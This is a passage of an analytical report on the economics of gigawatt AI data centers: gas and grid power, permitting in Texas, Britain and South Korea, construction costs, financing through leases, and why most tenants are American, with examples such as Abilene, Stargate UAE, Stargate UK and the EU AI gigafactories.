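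This result depends on high revenue. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centers earn $10 to 12 million per megawatt each year, about half the Carnegie figure. At that level, the cost of the chips alone would take up most of the revenue, and the cost of imported gas could lead to a loss. Anthropic's contract, at $15 billion a year for about 325,000 GPUs, is closer to the Carnegie figure. If each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, as the newer ones at Colossus 2 do, the contract comes to about $23 million per megawatt each year.

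The timing also counts against gas prices as the main explanation, because the United States already had most of the world's AI computing power before the war pushed up prices abroad. At $10 per million Btu, imported gas would cost a gigawatt campus $430 to 550 million a year more than American gas. That is about 2 percent of revenue, which is too little to explain the concentration. Canada and Norway are also rich in gas but don't have gigawatt campuses.

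Cheap gas does indirectly help developers move quickly, because it lets them use inefficient turbines. Burning 9 million Btu of gas per MWh instead of 7 million costs an American campus an extra $54 million a year, which is trivial compared with the value of starting early. In Japan or South Korea, the same inefficiency costs $526 million a year. A developer there would have a strong reason to wait for a combined-cycle plant and give up much of the speed that makes on-site gas attractive.

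### What will power Stargate UAE?

The Emirati government plans to power the 5 GW campus with nuclear, solar and gas, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The main power sources are at very different stages of development.

| Source | Capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing gas plants | The largest part of national supply | Operating |
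| Barakah nuclear plant | 5.6 GW | Operating |
| Al Dhafra, open-cycle gas | 1 GW | Under construction, due in 2027 |
| Solar farm with batteries | 1 GW around the clock | Under construction, due in 2027 |
| Taweelah C, combined-cycle gas | 2.6 GW | Financed, due in 2029 |
| Al Nouf, combined-cycle gas | 3.3 GW | Development team chosen in June 2026 |

Al Dhafra is the gas plant most closely tied to AI. TAQA and EWEC, two state-controlled utilities, say it will power data center projects (Zawya, *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing*). It costs about $980 million, roughly a fortieth as much as a gigawatt campus. Al Dhafra is an open-cycle plant, a type that usually runs for short periods, and The National's *Taqa and Ewec to develop 1GW gas turbine plant in Abu Dhabi* (2025) describes it as support for the solar project.

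The solar project is designed to deliver a steady gigawatt. According to MEED's *Unlocking AI's carbon conundrum* (2025), it combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, at a cost of $6 billion. The panels have to produce 24 gigawatt-hours a day, or 4.6 hours at full output, plus whatever the batteries lose. When full, the batteries can supply a gigawatt for 19 hours, which should cover a normal night, but dust or several cloudy days could leave a shortfall for Al Dhafra to fill. MEES, an energy newsletter, also reports that the project is meant to supply AI data centers.

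Both projects are due in 2027, too late for the planned start of Stargate UAE. Unless the campus has its own temporary generators, it must start on power from existing plants. No public document found confirms this directly, but the amount is small. The first phase opens with 200 MW of IT power, which needs 280 MW of electricity at 1.4 times the IT power. That is about a fifth of the output of one Barakah reactor.

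The full first phase, which Epoch AI expects in January 2028, needs about 1.4 GW. If Al Dhafra and the solar farm open on time, they can supply most of that, and existing plants would provide the rest. The two new projects can't dependably supply 2 GW together, because one backs up the other.

The bigger gas plants come too late for the first gigawatt. Taweelah C is due to start commercial operation in 2029 (MEED, *Consortium signs PPA for Taweelah C power plant*, 2026), and its developers completed the financing only in November 2026 (Enerdata, *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close*, 2026). Al Nouf seems to be at an even earlier stage (MEED, *Abu Dhabi selects team for 3.3GW Al-Nouf IPP*, 2026). These plants could serve the other 4 GW of the AI plan, but the rest of the economy needs power too. The emirate expects its total capacity to reach 50 GW (Rahman,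 *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*, 2026).

In Abu Dhabi, unlike in Memphis, the utilities add large plants to a shared grid. The campus can start before the plants are finished because the grid already has enough power for the first buildings. Gas matters here as one part of a national power supply that the state can expand on request.

### Turbine supply, reliability and emissions

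Gas turbines are scarce. Makers of large turbines have already sold most of their production for the next several years, and developers also compete for the smaller models. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion, on top of $925 million in orders that run to 2029. Solaris, SpaceX's main rental supplier, has committed 67 percent of its order book to SpaceX, according to Cleanview. Rental turbines were the quick option in 2024, but a newcomer may now face a long wait for them.

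Governments have to plan around the same shortage. MEED's *EtihadWE reserves turbines for 2.6GW Ajman plant* (2026) reports that an Emirati utility has already reserved gas and steam turbines for a planned 2.6 GW plant.

On-site gas power is also harder to manage at a gigawatt than at 100 MW. A large fleet of turbines needs constant maintenance, and the load of an AI training run can change by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, too fast for turbines to follow without batteries. Colossus 2 shows that a system of this size can work, at least for a while, but its owner has not published how often the power fails.

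Emissions grow with the number of turbines. The NAACP estimated that 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and later that 33 could emit 2,508 tons. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged total of more than 5,000 tons. These estimates come from one side in a lawsuit. The NAACP also calculated that the site could emit about 26 times as much as the regional utility's nearby combined-cycle plant. Neighbors also complain about the noise, despite a $7 million sound wall.

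Burning enough gas to supply a gigawatt also releases 3.3 to 4.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In the European Union, the owner would have to buy an allowance for each tonne. At an illustrative price of €70 each, the allowances would cost €230 to 290 million a year, more than the fuel itself costs at an American campus.

### What a gas importer could copy

A gas-importing country could run a data center on gas turbines while it builds the grid connection. For a 50 MW project such as Loughton, near London, which lost Microsoft as its tenant, gas at the European price would cost $90 to 115 million a year. Using the Carnegie figures for the United States, a three-year delay would reduce the value of a data center that size by about $800 million. Three years of gas and the turbines to burn it would cost roughly half as much. Price alone would not have ruled out turbines at Loughton,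 although a site so close to London might not get permission for them.

Importers could also copy the choice of site at Southaven, a former power station that still had high-voltage lines. Britain, Germany and Japan all have closed or little-used power stations, many with a pipeline, a substation and neighbors used to industry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments support clean on-site power, including solar microgrids and direct supply from wind farms, as another way to supply power during the wait.

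Copying Abu Dhabi's solar project would be harder. Its electricity costs about $60 per MWh, less than a third of the fuel cost alone for a gas plant paying Europe's October price. But Britain and Germany get much less sun, especially in winter, when a 19-hour battery would run down after a few dark days. Land is a problem in Japan and South Korea, since 5.2 GW of panels covers roughly 50 to 100 square kilometers.

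No gas importer can match the price or security of American supply. A gigawatt of turbines would burn about 20 LNG cargoes a year, and in a shortage the campus would compete with homes and factories for them. The head of Germany's competition authority said in November that the country must prepare for higher and more volatile prices than before 2021 (Hoisch, 2026, *Germany should not expect return to low, stable wholesale gas prices soon*). An importer that plans to run a campus on gas until it connects to the grid therefore needs a firm connection date. If the connection is delayed by several years, as it was at Loughton, the fuel bill can cancel out the entire benefit of starting early.

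## Why do land, grid connections and permits take longer in middle powers?

A developer who wants grid power for a large campus needs up to three kinds of approval. A local or national authority has to permit the buildings, and the grid operator has to agree to supply them. If the supply depends on a new power line, someone also has to approve the route. New lines usually take longest, and a data center developer has little control over them. Stargate Abilene moved quickly in part because another company had prepared the land and grid connection before the AI developers arrived.

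### Abilene from land to first power

The campus began as a plan for Bitcoin mining. Lancium, an energy company from Houston, wanted to bring large electricity users close to the wind and solar farms of West Texas. It chose about 800 acres at Abilene, a city of some 120,000 people. The city and the surrounding county approved the project in December 2021 (Development Corporation of Abilene, *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium*, 2021), almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. The campus would start at 200 MW and could grow to more than a gigawatt.

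Lancium still owns the land and electrical infrastructure and leases part of the site to Crusoe, which constructs the buildings. The table draws on Epoch AI, Baxtel's *Lancium*, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), Lockwood, and Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a filing with the Texas utility regulator.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | City and county approve the project and its tax abatements |
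| 2022 | Lancium builds a 200 MW substation, which it expands in 2024 |
| May 2024 | Land clearing starts for the first two buildings |
| January 2025 | Permit application for a 360 MW on-site gas plant |
| March 2025 | Local authorities announce approval for up to eight buildings; Lancium reports full grid approval for 1,200 MW |
| June 2025 | Oracle starts delivering racks |
| September 2025 | First building in full operation |
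| March 2026 | A contractor finishes energizing the larger substation |

The first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, but 45 months from the first local approval. Lancium used the 29 months between that approval and land clearing to prepare the site, and Epoch judges that the expanded substation could power the first two buildings. The 45 months are therefore the better comparison for a British developer starting with a bare field.

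The city set aside about 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers) and required at least 57 full-time jobs, according to city documents seen by Bloomberg (2025). Lancium had promised the same number of jobs in 2021, when it and its customers planned to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years. The eight buildings and their chips cost about $31 billion by Epoch's estimate, 13 times the investment planned in 2021. Oracle (2025) expects nearly 1,700 permanent jobs at the campus and a nearby expansion.

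Abilene's on-site gas plant probably mattered less than the turbines did at Colossus. Abilene's developers got an initial permit for turbines within two weeks of applying, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But only five of the ten turbines were in place when the first building opened, and Oracle has described the plant as a backup to the grid. Epoch lists the campus's power supply as a mix of grid power and on-site gas.

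OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that the plan collapsed in March 2026 after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reports that Microsoft took over the project three weeks later, with two buildings and a new 900 MW gas plant. A prepared site is useful to more than one customer, so losing a tenant need not stop construction.

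### The rules that made Texas quick

Texas regulators, not federal ones, make most decisions about the state's nearly separate grid. Lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges attribute the state's appeal to data center developers partly to its streamlined processes for development and grid connection (Tsveklova and Jamison, 2025, *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers*).

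Many grid operators make a new power station wait to connect until the network can carry its full output at busy times. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lets it connect first and cuts its output when lines are full. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that projects connect in two to three years in ERCOT, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Data centers aren't covered by this rule, but they benefit when new plants can start sooner.

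Lancium also applied early. By March 2025 it was describing the state's transmission system as "sold out". It said in its filing that ERCOT's approvals of large loads had stagnated for a year and that most new projects needed new transmission lines or equipment. Lancium had a commercial interest in saying so, because it wanted the state to approve about 1,000 miles of new lines for future campuses, but the later growth of the queue supports its account.

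### The 2025 law on large loads

Texas tightened its rules in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that a developer now has to pay $100,000 toward grid studies and disclose whether it controls the site. It also has to disclose any similar project it is considering in Texas, because companies often apply in several places and build in only one. The law also requires new large loads to reduce their use in grid emergencies.

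A $100,000 fee can't deter many speculators when a gigawatt campus costs $38 billion, so the law also requires the state's utility commission to set a standard for financial commitments. In March 2026 the commission voted to publish a draft rule that would place substantial obligations on loads of 75 MW or more, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026).

In June the commission also approved a process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies qualified projects of 75 MW or more together. ERCOT (2026) says it is the first American grid operator to do this for large users. A single study makes it easier to plan lines for a whole region, but the final transmission plan isn't due until fall 2027, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Developers in the batch will wait for the plan about as long as Crusoe took to build and open its first building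 at Abilene.

A developer can connect more easily by building its own generation, which reduces the transmission capacity it needs, or by letting ERCOT cut its power when local lines are under stress, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). A campus with no grid connection generally falls outside the process, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). The new rules therefore give developers another reason to install gas turbines. Just across the county line from Abilene, the developer Vantage is already building a 2 GW Stargate campus that will run on its own gas plant.

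### Is land scarce, or only land beside a strong substation?

The United Kingdom and South Korea both have room for a campus, although they are far more crowded than West Texas. The Abilene campus covers 3.5 square kilometers, which is less than 0.002 percent of the United Kingdom's area and less than 0.004 percent of South Korea's.

The price of land isn't decisive either. In its filing, Lancium assumes $7,500 an acre for power line routes in northern Texas. Even at a hundred times that price, 875 acres would add only about 2 percent to the cost of the Abilene campus.

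Developers struggle to assemble several square kilometers of land beside a substation with a gigawatt of spare capacity. In a densely settled country, the fields around such a substation may belong to many people, and any of them can refuse to sell or hold out for more money. People living nearby object to noise and traffic. A developer can look farther away for a large estate with a single owner, but will then need a new high-voltage line across other people's land.

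Large research sites, like old power stations, can solve both the land and the grid problem because their land has a single owner and a strong grid connection. Some governments, such as France's, have prepared sites themselves. In the UAE, officials can also direct the utilities that supply the sites.

### Planning and the grid queue in Britain

In England the local council usually decides whether a data center can go ahead. Its target is 13 weeks for a major application, or 16 if the project needs an environmental impact assessment, but the council and the developer can agree on a later date. If the council grants permission, opponents have six weeks to challenge it in the High Court. The permission stays valid during the case, but the court can cancel it if the decision was unlawful, and the council then has to decide again. A developer who orders equipment before the case ends may therefore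 have no site for it.

Ministers decide on most major overhead lines in England through a separate process, so a developer can get the council's permission for a building and still wait years for electricity. Grid delays alone were enough to make the Loughton project lose its tenant.

Great Britain has a long queue for grid connections. Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid* reports that 140 proposed data centers want about 50 GW, more than Great Britain's peak demand. The country's existing data centers have a total capacity of about 1.6 GW, according to evidence given to the UK Parliament. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected figures showing a wait of five to seven years, though about three in Scotland.

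Much of the queue is probably speculative. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. If the same share dropped out in Britain, about 17 GW would remain, still nearly three times the 6 GW of AI data centers the government expects the country to need by 2030.

### What have the AI Growth Zones delivered?

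The British government's main response is the AI Growth Zone, an area where it promises faster planning decisions and better access to power. Applicants have to show that each zone can support at least 500 MW of AI infrastructure. The government plans to remove speculative projects from the grid queue and reserve capacity for the zones. It also wants to let developers build their own high-voltage connections, which would give them some control over the slowest step.

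By May 2026 there were five zones, and companies had committed more than £28 billion to them, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). That would pay for roughly a gigawatt at Epoch's cost estimate, but the companies have only promised the money.

Culham in Oxfordshire, the first AI Growth Zone, is a good test of planning because the closure of a fusion experiment there freed up a strong grid connection. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports that the surrounding district granted eight relevant permissions in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025, the year the government created the zone.

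These numbers are crude, since a single permission could cover a whole campus and many of the applications in the zones are minor. The zone was also new, but a site with both land and power should have attracted developers quickly if the grid were the only obstacle. Andrew Lloyd of Search Acumen, the property data firm that analyzed the figures, suggests that developers may not pay for planning applications until they are more certain about grid connections, government policy and customers.

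The other zones have made some progress. North Tyneside granted ten relevant permissions in 2025, up from four, although many of the projects began before the area joined a zone in September. In South Wales, the cloud company Nebius has agreed to install AI equipment at a campus in Newport, the first such commitment there.

The North East zone shows that designation does not guarantee that a project will go ahead. The zone includes Cobalt Park, which OpenAI had named as a site for Stargate UK before pausing the project. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that Cobalt Park is in talks with several other potential customers and that the government will set up a delivery unit to give investors a single point of contact.

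According to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government has since set up an AI Taskforce that reports directly to him. That reporting line may help when departments disagree, but no zone is yet known to have 500 MW of AI equipment running.

### Power lines and impact assessments in South Korea

South Korea's main problem is that most demand is around Seoul, while many large power stations are far off on the coasts. The country needs long transmission lines to connect them, but more than half of its grid upgrades are behind schedule. The line from the east coast to the capital region was due in 2019 and is running eight years late, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

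Cho Dae-geun, an adviser at the law firm Kim & Chang, says an AI data center takes one to two years to build but expanding the grid can take up to ten, Digital Today reports. A Korean developer could therefore finish a data center years before the grid can power it.

KEPCO, South Korea's state-controlled utility, estimated that it could supply 4,718 MW of the 7,343 MW that data centers had requested, or 64 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2038 Data Center Power Consumption Projected at 30 TWh*. The 4,718 MW was for 76 projects, an average of 62 MW each. Being able to supply many sites of that size doesn't mean KEPCO can deliver a gigawatt to a single site.

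To keep data centers from crowding into the Seoul area, the government introduced an assessment of how each large power user would affect the grid. The law behind it took effect in June 2024, according to Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*. A trial began that August, and no operator had passed by early December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government*. Four months is a short trial, but a developer choosing a country at the time would have had no example of an operator passing.

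The National Assembly relaxed the rules in May 2026 with a special act on AI data centers. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that projects outside the Seoul area no longer need the assessment. Under the act, if the authorities haven't decided on an assessment within 150 days, the project counts as approved the next day. The act also limits a separate review of energy use to 90 days.

The time limits alone probably won't save much time, because a developer who waits ten years for a power line gains little from an answer within five months. The exemption could matter more. It makes sites near the power stations more attractive, and a campus there might not depend on the delayed lines to Seoul. But the act is too recent to have produced a large campus.

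South Korea has also passed a law to get power lines built faster, under which the national government plans to lead the grid's expansion. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) leaves open whether this will be enough to overcome long permitting delays and local opposition. People along the route may still resist a line even when a time limit can force an official to decide.

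### American approvals are slowing

The American advantage is much smaller in some places than it is on average nationally. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compiled these waits for a grid connection from the International Energy Agency and local reporting.

| Place | Reported wait for a new data center |
|---|---|
| Germany | Up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5 to 7 years |
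| Tokyo region | More than 5 years |
| California | 3 years |
| United States overall | 1 to 3 years |

Some of these figures are maximums and others are typical ranges, so the order is only approximate. Still, a developer in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, can wait as long as one in Germany. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines in general would be closer to Germany's if developers couldn't use on-site power.

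Even Texas stopped approving data center connections on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit the projects before any more could connect to the grid. ERCOT had connection requests for about 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, with about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Argus Media's *Texas halts data center approvals* (2026). If two-thirds of the requests were dropped, as industry insiders' experience suggests, the rest would still be nearly twice the record.

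Besides electricity, the audit covers developers' water use, owners, tax incentives and effects on local communities. Developers have to report this information, and regulators must refuse to connect projects that don't comply. Abbott was under pressure from officials in both parties, and local governments across Texas were pursuing moratoriums on data centers.

ERCOT (2026) paused its Batch Zero study and stopped letting data centers of 75 MW or more switch on. A month later, it resumed part of the process and gave projects conditional places in the study, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). But Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that the first 300 or so projects weren't expected to move forward until mid-December. ERCOT planned to file its report on 10 December, according to Utility Dive.

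ERCOT's pause adds to the doubt about the last two buildings at Abilene. Epoch assumes they started on 1 November, when the pause was still in force. The campus already had grid approval for its full 1,200 MW, so the pause may not have applied to it, but neither Oracle nor ERCOT is known to have confirmed this.

State environmental regulators also stopped approving permits for data centers. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that they resumed their reviews in November. For several months, a developer could not count on getting a turbine permit in two weeks, as Abilene had.

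Local opposition has spread to places that long welcomed the industry. In September the board of Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications, DCD reported. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider it unlikely to take effect but describe the opposition behind it as a "genuine political groundswell". Opponents are worried about electricity prices, the environment and jobs, among other things, and faster permitting would not address those concerns.

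### Federal attempts to speed things up

The US federal government has tried to shorten the process, but states and local authorities issue most of the permits a campus needs. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centers and to make federal land available for them. The order can help projects that use federal land or need a federal permit. The Abilene campus didn't depend on it, because construction there had begun on private land more than a year earlier.

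Federal regulators have more power over grid connections outside Texas. In June 2026 they ordered regional grid operators to reconsider how they connect large loads. Several operators submitted their plans only in November, so these reforms can't yet have shortened the wait for any campus. The Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit over SpaceXAI's turbines in Mississippi but failed.

So far, developers have gained more from moving to another state than from federal action. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana went through construction and air-quality permitting at the same time and had nearly 500 MW operating within 18 months. Developers who can't build in Loudoun County can try Indiana or Ohio, and those waiting for the Texas grid can apply elsewhere or generate their own power.

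A middle power usually offers developers fewer alternatives. South Korea has one main utility, KEPCO, so a developer who can't get a connection near Seoul has to deal with the same company everywhere else. In Britain, waits are shorter in Scotland, but most of the country shares one grid queue. American developers can also keep building campuses approved before the queues grew, which may preserve the US lead for several years even if new American projects take as long as European ones.

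## Who pays for a gigawatt campus, and who agrees to use it?

A developer who has land, permits and a grid connection still has to find tens of billions of dollars and a customer for the computing power. Investors usually don't commit money until the customer has signed a contract.

### What a gigawatt costs

Published estimates range from about $30 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, partly because they measure different gigawatts. In November 2025 Epoch AI put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. At Colossus 2, all the IT equipment together draws about 1.14 times as much as the servers alone, and Epoch puts facility power at around 1.3 times IT power. Dividing by each ratio in turn gives:

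$44 billion ÷ 1.14 = $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power

$39 billion ÷ 1.3 = $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power

The first result nearly matches Epoch's other estimate, $38 billion, and the second matches Epoch's figure for facility power. CRA's much lower figure of $12 million per megawatt is about the same as Epoch's estimate for everything except the computing equipment, so it probably excludes most of the chips.

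The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of the total cost, transformers 5 percent, backup power supplies 4 percent and cooling another 4 percent, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The table applies those shares to a $38 billion campus and takes the cost of computing equipment from Epoch's estimate.

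| Part of a campus with 1 GW of IT power | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $26 billion |
| Turbines, generators, transformers and backup power | $6 billion |
| Cooling | $1.5 billion |
| Buildings, land, labor and other equipment | $4.5 billion |

The last row is the least certain. Bernstein counts nearly a third of the total as mechanical and electrical systems, so some of that row is probably wiring and pipes.

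The cost per gigawatt also depends on the chip generation. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a higher figure for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. These chips do more computing per watt, so each calculation may not cost more, but the buyer still has to raise more money for each campus.

Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year. In its model, each dollar spent on servers and networking adds 24 cents to the annual cost, enough to repay the money with a return over the equipment's life. Each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents. With the split above, computing equipment costs about $6.2 billion a year and the rest of the campus about $1.6 billion. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion. The total would rise to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and fall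 to $7 billion if it lasted seven.

### Company budgets and public budgets

The largest American companies can afford several gigawatt campuses a year. The table compares the capital spending forecasts that three of them gave investors in early 2026 with public programs in middle powers and the EU.

| Spender | Amount | Gigawatts at $38 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | About $200 billion | 5.3 |
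| Alphabet (Google), 2026 | $175–185 billion | 4.6–4.9 |
| Meta, 2026 | $115–135 billion | 3.0–3.6 |
| EU gigafactories, all planned public money | €10 billion over several years | 0.3 |
| South Korea's AI budget, 2026 | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) | 0.2 |
| Canada's 2024 AI computing program | C$2 billion over five years | 0.04 |

The company totals include ordinary cloud equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The Korean budget also pays for research and training. If only half of Amazon's spending went to AI, that half would still be about 14 times the Korean budget.

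The gap doesn't explain much by itself, because private companies pay for the American campuses. A middle power with a small public budget could still have one if private investors were willing to build it.

### Cash or a lease

A hyperscaler can pay for a campus from the profits of its existing business. If it borrows, lenders can rely on the earnings of the whole company rather than those of one site. It can also build before it has customers for all the capacity, because its own services and many cloud clients can use the rest.

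A specialist developer usually has to borrow against a lease. Crusoe and its partners raised about $15 billion in debt and equity for the eight buildings at Abilene, with Oracle as the tenant. Crusoe's lenders therefore depend on Oracle's rent, and Oracle depends on OpenAI's payments for computing power.

A simplified example shows how much a developer depends on a tenant's rent to repay its debt. Suppose a developer spends $12 billion on buildings and power equipment for a gigawatt and borrows 80 percent of it for 15 years at 7 percent interest. The repayments come to about $1.05 billion a year. Occam Edge's figures from public leases imply rent of about $1.8 billion a year for a gigawatt, or 1.7 times the repayments. Without a tenant, the developer would still owe about $88 million a month but have no rent to pay it with.

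The lender could seize the campus, but very few companies could use one that size. Microsoft did take over the abandoned Abilene expansion within three weeks, though that was in Texas during a shortage of computing power. A lender planning for 15 years can't count on finding a similar company to take over.

The tenant's finances also matter to lenders. In 2025 the developer TeraWulf had a site in New York State and a tenant, the small cloud company Fluidstack. Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations to help TeraWulf borrow, so lenders did not have to rely on Fluidstack alone for the rent.

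Some hyperscalers combine both methods. Meta formed a $27 billion joint venture for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The funds own 80 percent of the venture. Meta leases the campus from the venture and has guaranteed part of the campus's value if it ends the lease. Investors provide most of the money because Meta is the tenant.

A good site still matters to lenders, mainly because a tenant can withdraw from a bad one, as Microsoft did at Loughton. But a good site alone doesn't attract funding on this scale. Lancium's site at Abilene, for example, had a substation more than a year before work on the first AI buildings began.

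### Do middle powers lack capital?

A gigawatt campus costs $38 billion, about 1 percent of Britain's annual economic output. The money need not come from Britain, since investors can move capital across borders much more easily than grid operators can move power.

Japan and Norway both have large sums to invest, but neither has an operating gigawatt campus. Japan is one of the world's largest foreign investors, and SoftBank, its best-known technology investor, is a partner in Stargate. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about $2 trillion, enough to build more than 50 one-gigawatt campuses, and owns shares in the American hyperscalers. Norway is the weaker example of a country with capital but no campus, because the fund may invest only abroad and a Norwegian developer would have to find other investors.

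Gulf investors also finance data centers abroad. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among the first backers of Stargate and has joined a plan for a large campus near Paris. The UAE has separately promised to invest in American data centers.

Developers in middle powers can attract investors too. Nscale, the British company behind Loughton and Stargate UK, had raised another $2 billion by the spring of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* (2026). It planned 1.3 GW across Britain, Norway and the United States, and its problem at Loughton was grid power rather than money.

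Capital may still cost more in some countries, especially for a developer without a famous tenant. In the example above, raising the interest rate from 7 to 10 percent would increase repayments from $1.05 billion to $1.26 billion a year. This would hurt the developer far less than losing the tenant, because the rent would still cover the debt.

Much of the European data center market already works this way. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a European Commission assessment that developers often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. Many European developers rely on leases to American companies to raise money.

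### Why are the customers nearly all American?

A customer who takes a whole gigawatt has to cover about $8.5 billion in costs each year for many years. Anthropic already pays SpaceXAI $15 billion a year, and OpenAI's revenue has been running at about $50 billion a year since September 2026. Mistral, the best-known European developer of AI models, said in early 2026 that it expected revenue of more than €1 billion for the year. Even if it spent all of that revenue on a gigawatt, it would cover only about a seventh of the annual cost.

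Some other companies in middle powers have enough money but no use for so much computing. Samsung, for example, invests tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly in factories that make chips and screens. To fill a gigawatt campus, a company needs either a leading AI model or a very large cloud business.

American companies built the largest cloud and advertising businesses before the AI boom, which gave them customers around the world and the cash to build early. They also invested in the leading AI developers, which became their largest computing customers. China has companies of similar size, but American export controls limit which chips they can buy.

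A middle power may not need a domestic customer, though. OpenAI is the main customer for Stargate UAE, and Microsoft was ready to lease Loughton. An American company can sign a lease in Britain or France if it expects power there on time.

Customers and power are therefore hard to treat as separate explanations. Slow grid connections drive customers away, and a developer without a customer finds it harder to pay for a grid connection or on-site turbines. Still, the shortage of customers is more fundamental than the shortage of capital, because investors have shown they will follow a strong tenant to another country.

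### Stargate UK in megawatts

OpenAI's British project was far too small to test whether a middle power can host a gigawatt campus. Each GPU at Abilene needs roughly 2 kilowatts of IT power, which by Epoch AI's definition includes its share of the power for processors, storage and network switches.

| Stage of Stargate UK | GPUs | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial plan | 8,000 | About 16 MW | 20–23 MW |
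| Possible later size | 31,000 | About 64 MW | 77–89 MW |

At its largest, the project would have had about a fifteenth of a gigawatt of IT power across several sites. Nscale named only one of them, Cobalt Park, where existing data centers have about 35 MW.

OpenAI had also promised too little for a lender to finance a building. The announcement said OpenAI would "explore offtake" of the first 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and it described the company's agreement with the British government as non-binding. When OpenAI paused the project in April, Computer Weekly found no planning applications for more data center capacity at Cobalt Park.

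OpenAI's complaint about energy costs was reasonable. If British electricity costs three times as much as American electricity, power for the largest version of the project would cost about $75 million a year more than in the United States. That would add 14 percent to the total cost of an American site of that size, which is about $540 million a year in Epoch's cost model. British power was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025, but by April the Iran war had made the outlook worse.

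The regulatory complaint is less convincing. In late March the British government had retreated from a plan to let companies train AI on copyrighted works. That could discourage a company from training models in Britain, but a data center there could still serve users. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable" because other European countries have similar copyright disputes. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans might well have contributed.

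Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, pointed to OpenAI's upcoming public listing, fragile chip supplies and uncertain returns on AI. He also suggested that OpenAI might be using the pause to press the government for clearer support.

These explanations are compatible, and no public evidence shows how much each one mattered. But OpenAI was cutting back generally and had no binding commitment to Britain, so it could leave without losing much. High electricity prices probably made Stargate UK an easy project to drop.

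### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU is trying to use public money to make up part of the missing demand. Its proposed AI gigafactories are computing centers for training and running large models, several times bigger than the "AI factories" it already supports. Despite the name, they don't have to reach a gigawatt.

The European Commission announced its AI gigafactory program in February 2025 and initially planned three to five sites. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). These were easy to submit and committed nobody to build. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, planned to open the formal competition in the last quarter of 2025, but first needed a change in the law, which took effect in January 2026. It opened the competition on 30 July 2026, for up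 to seven sites.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets these minimum sizes:

| | Medium (four planned) | Large (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| First phase, indicative power | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Full size, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Full size, IT power | 120 MW | 150 MW |

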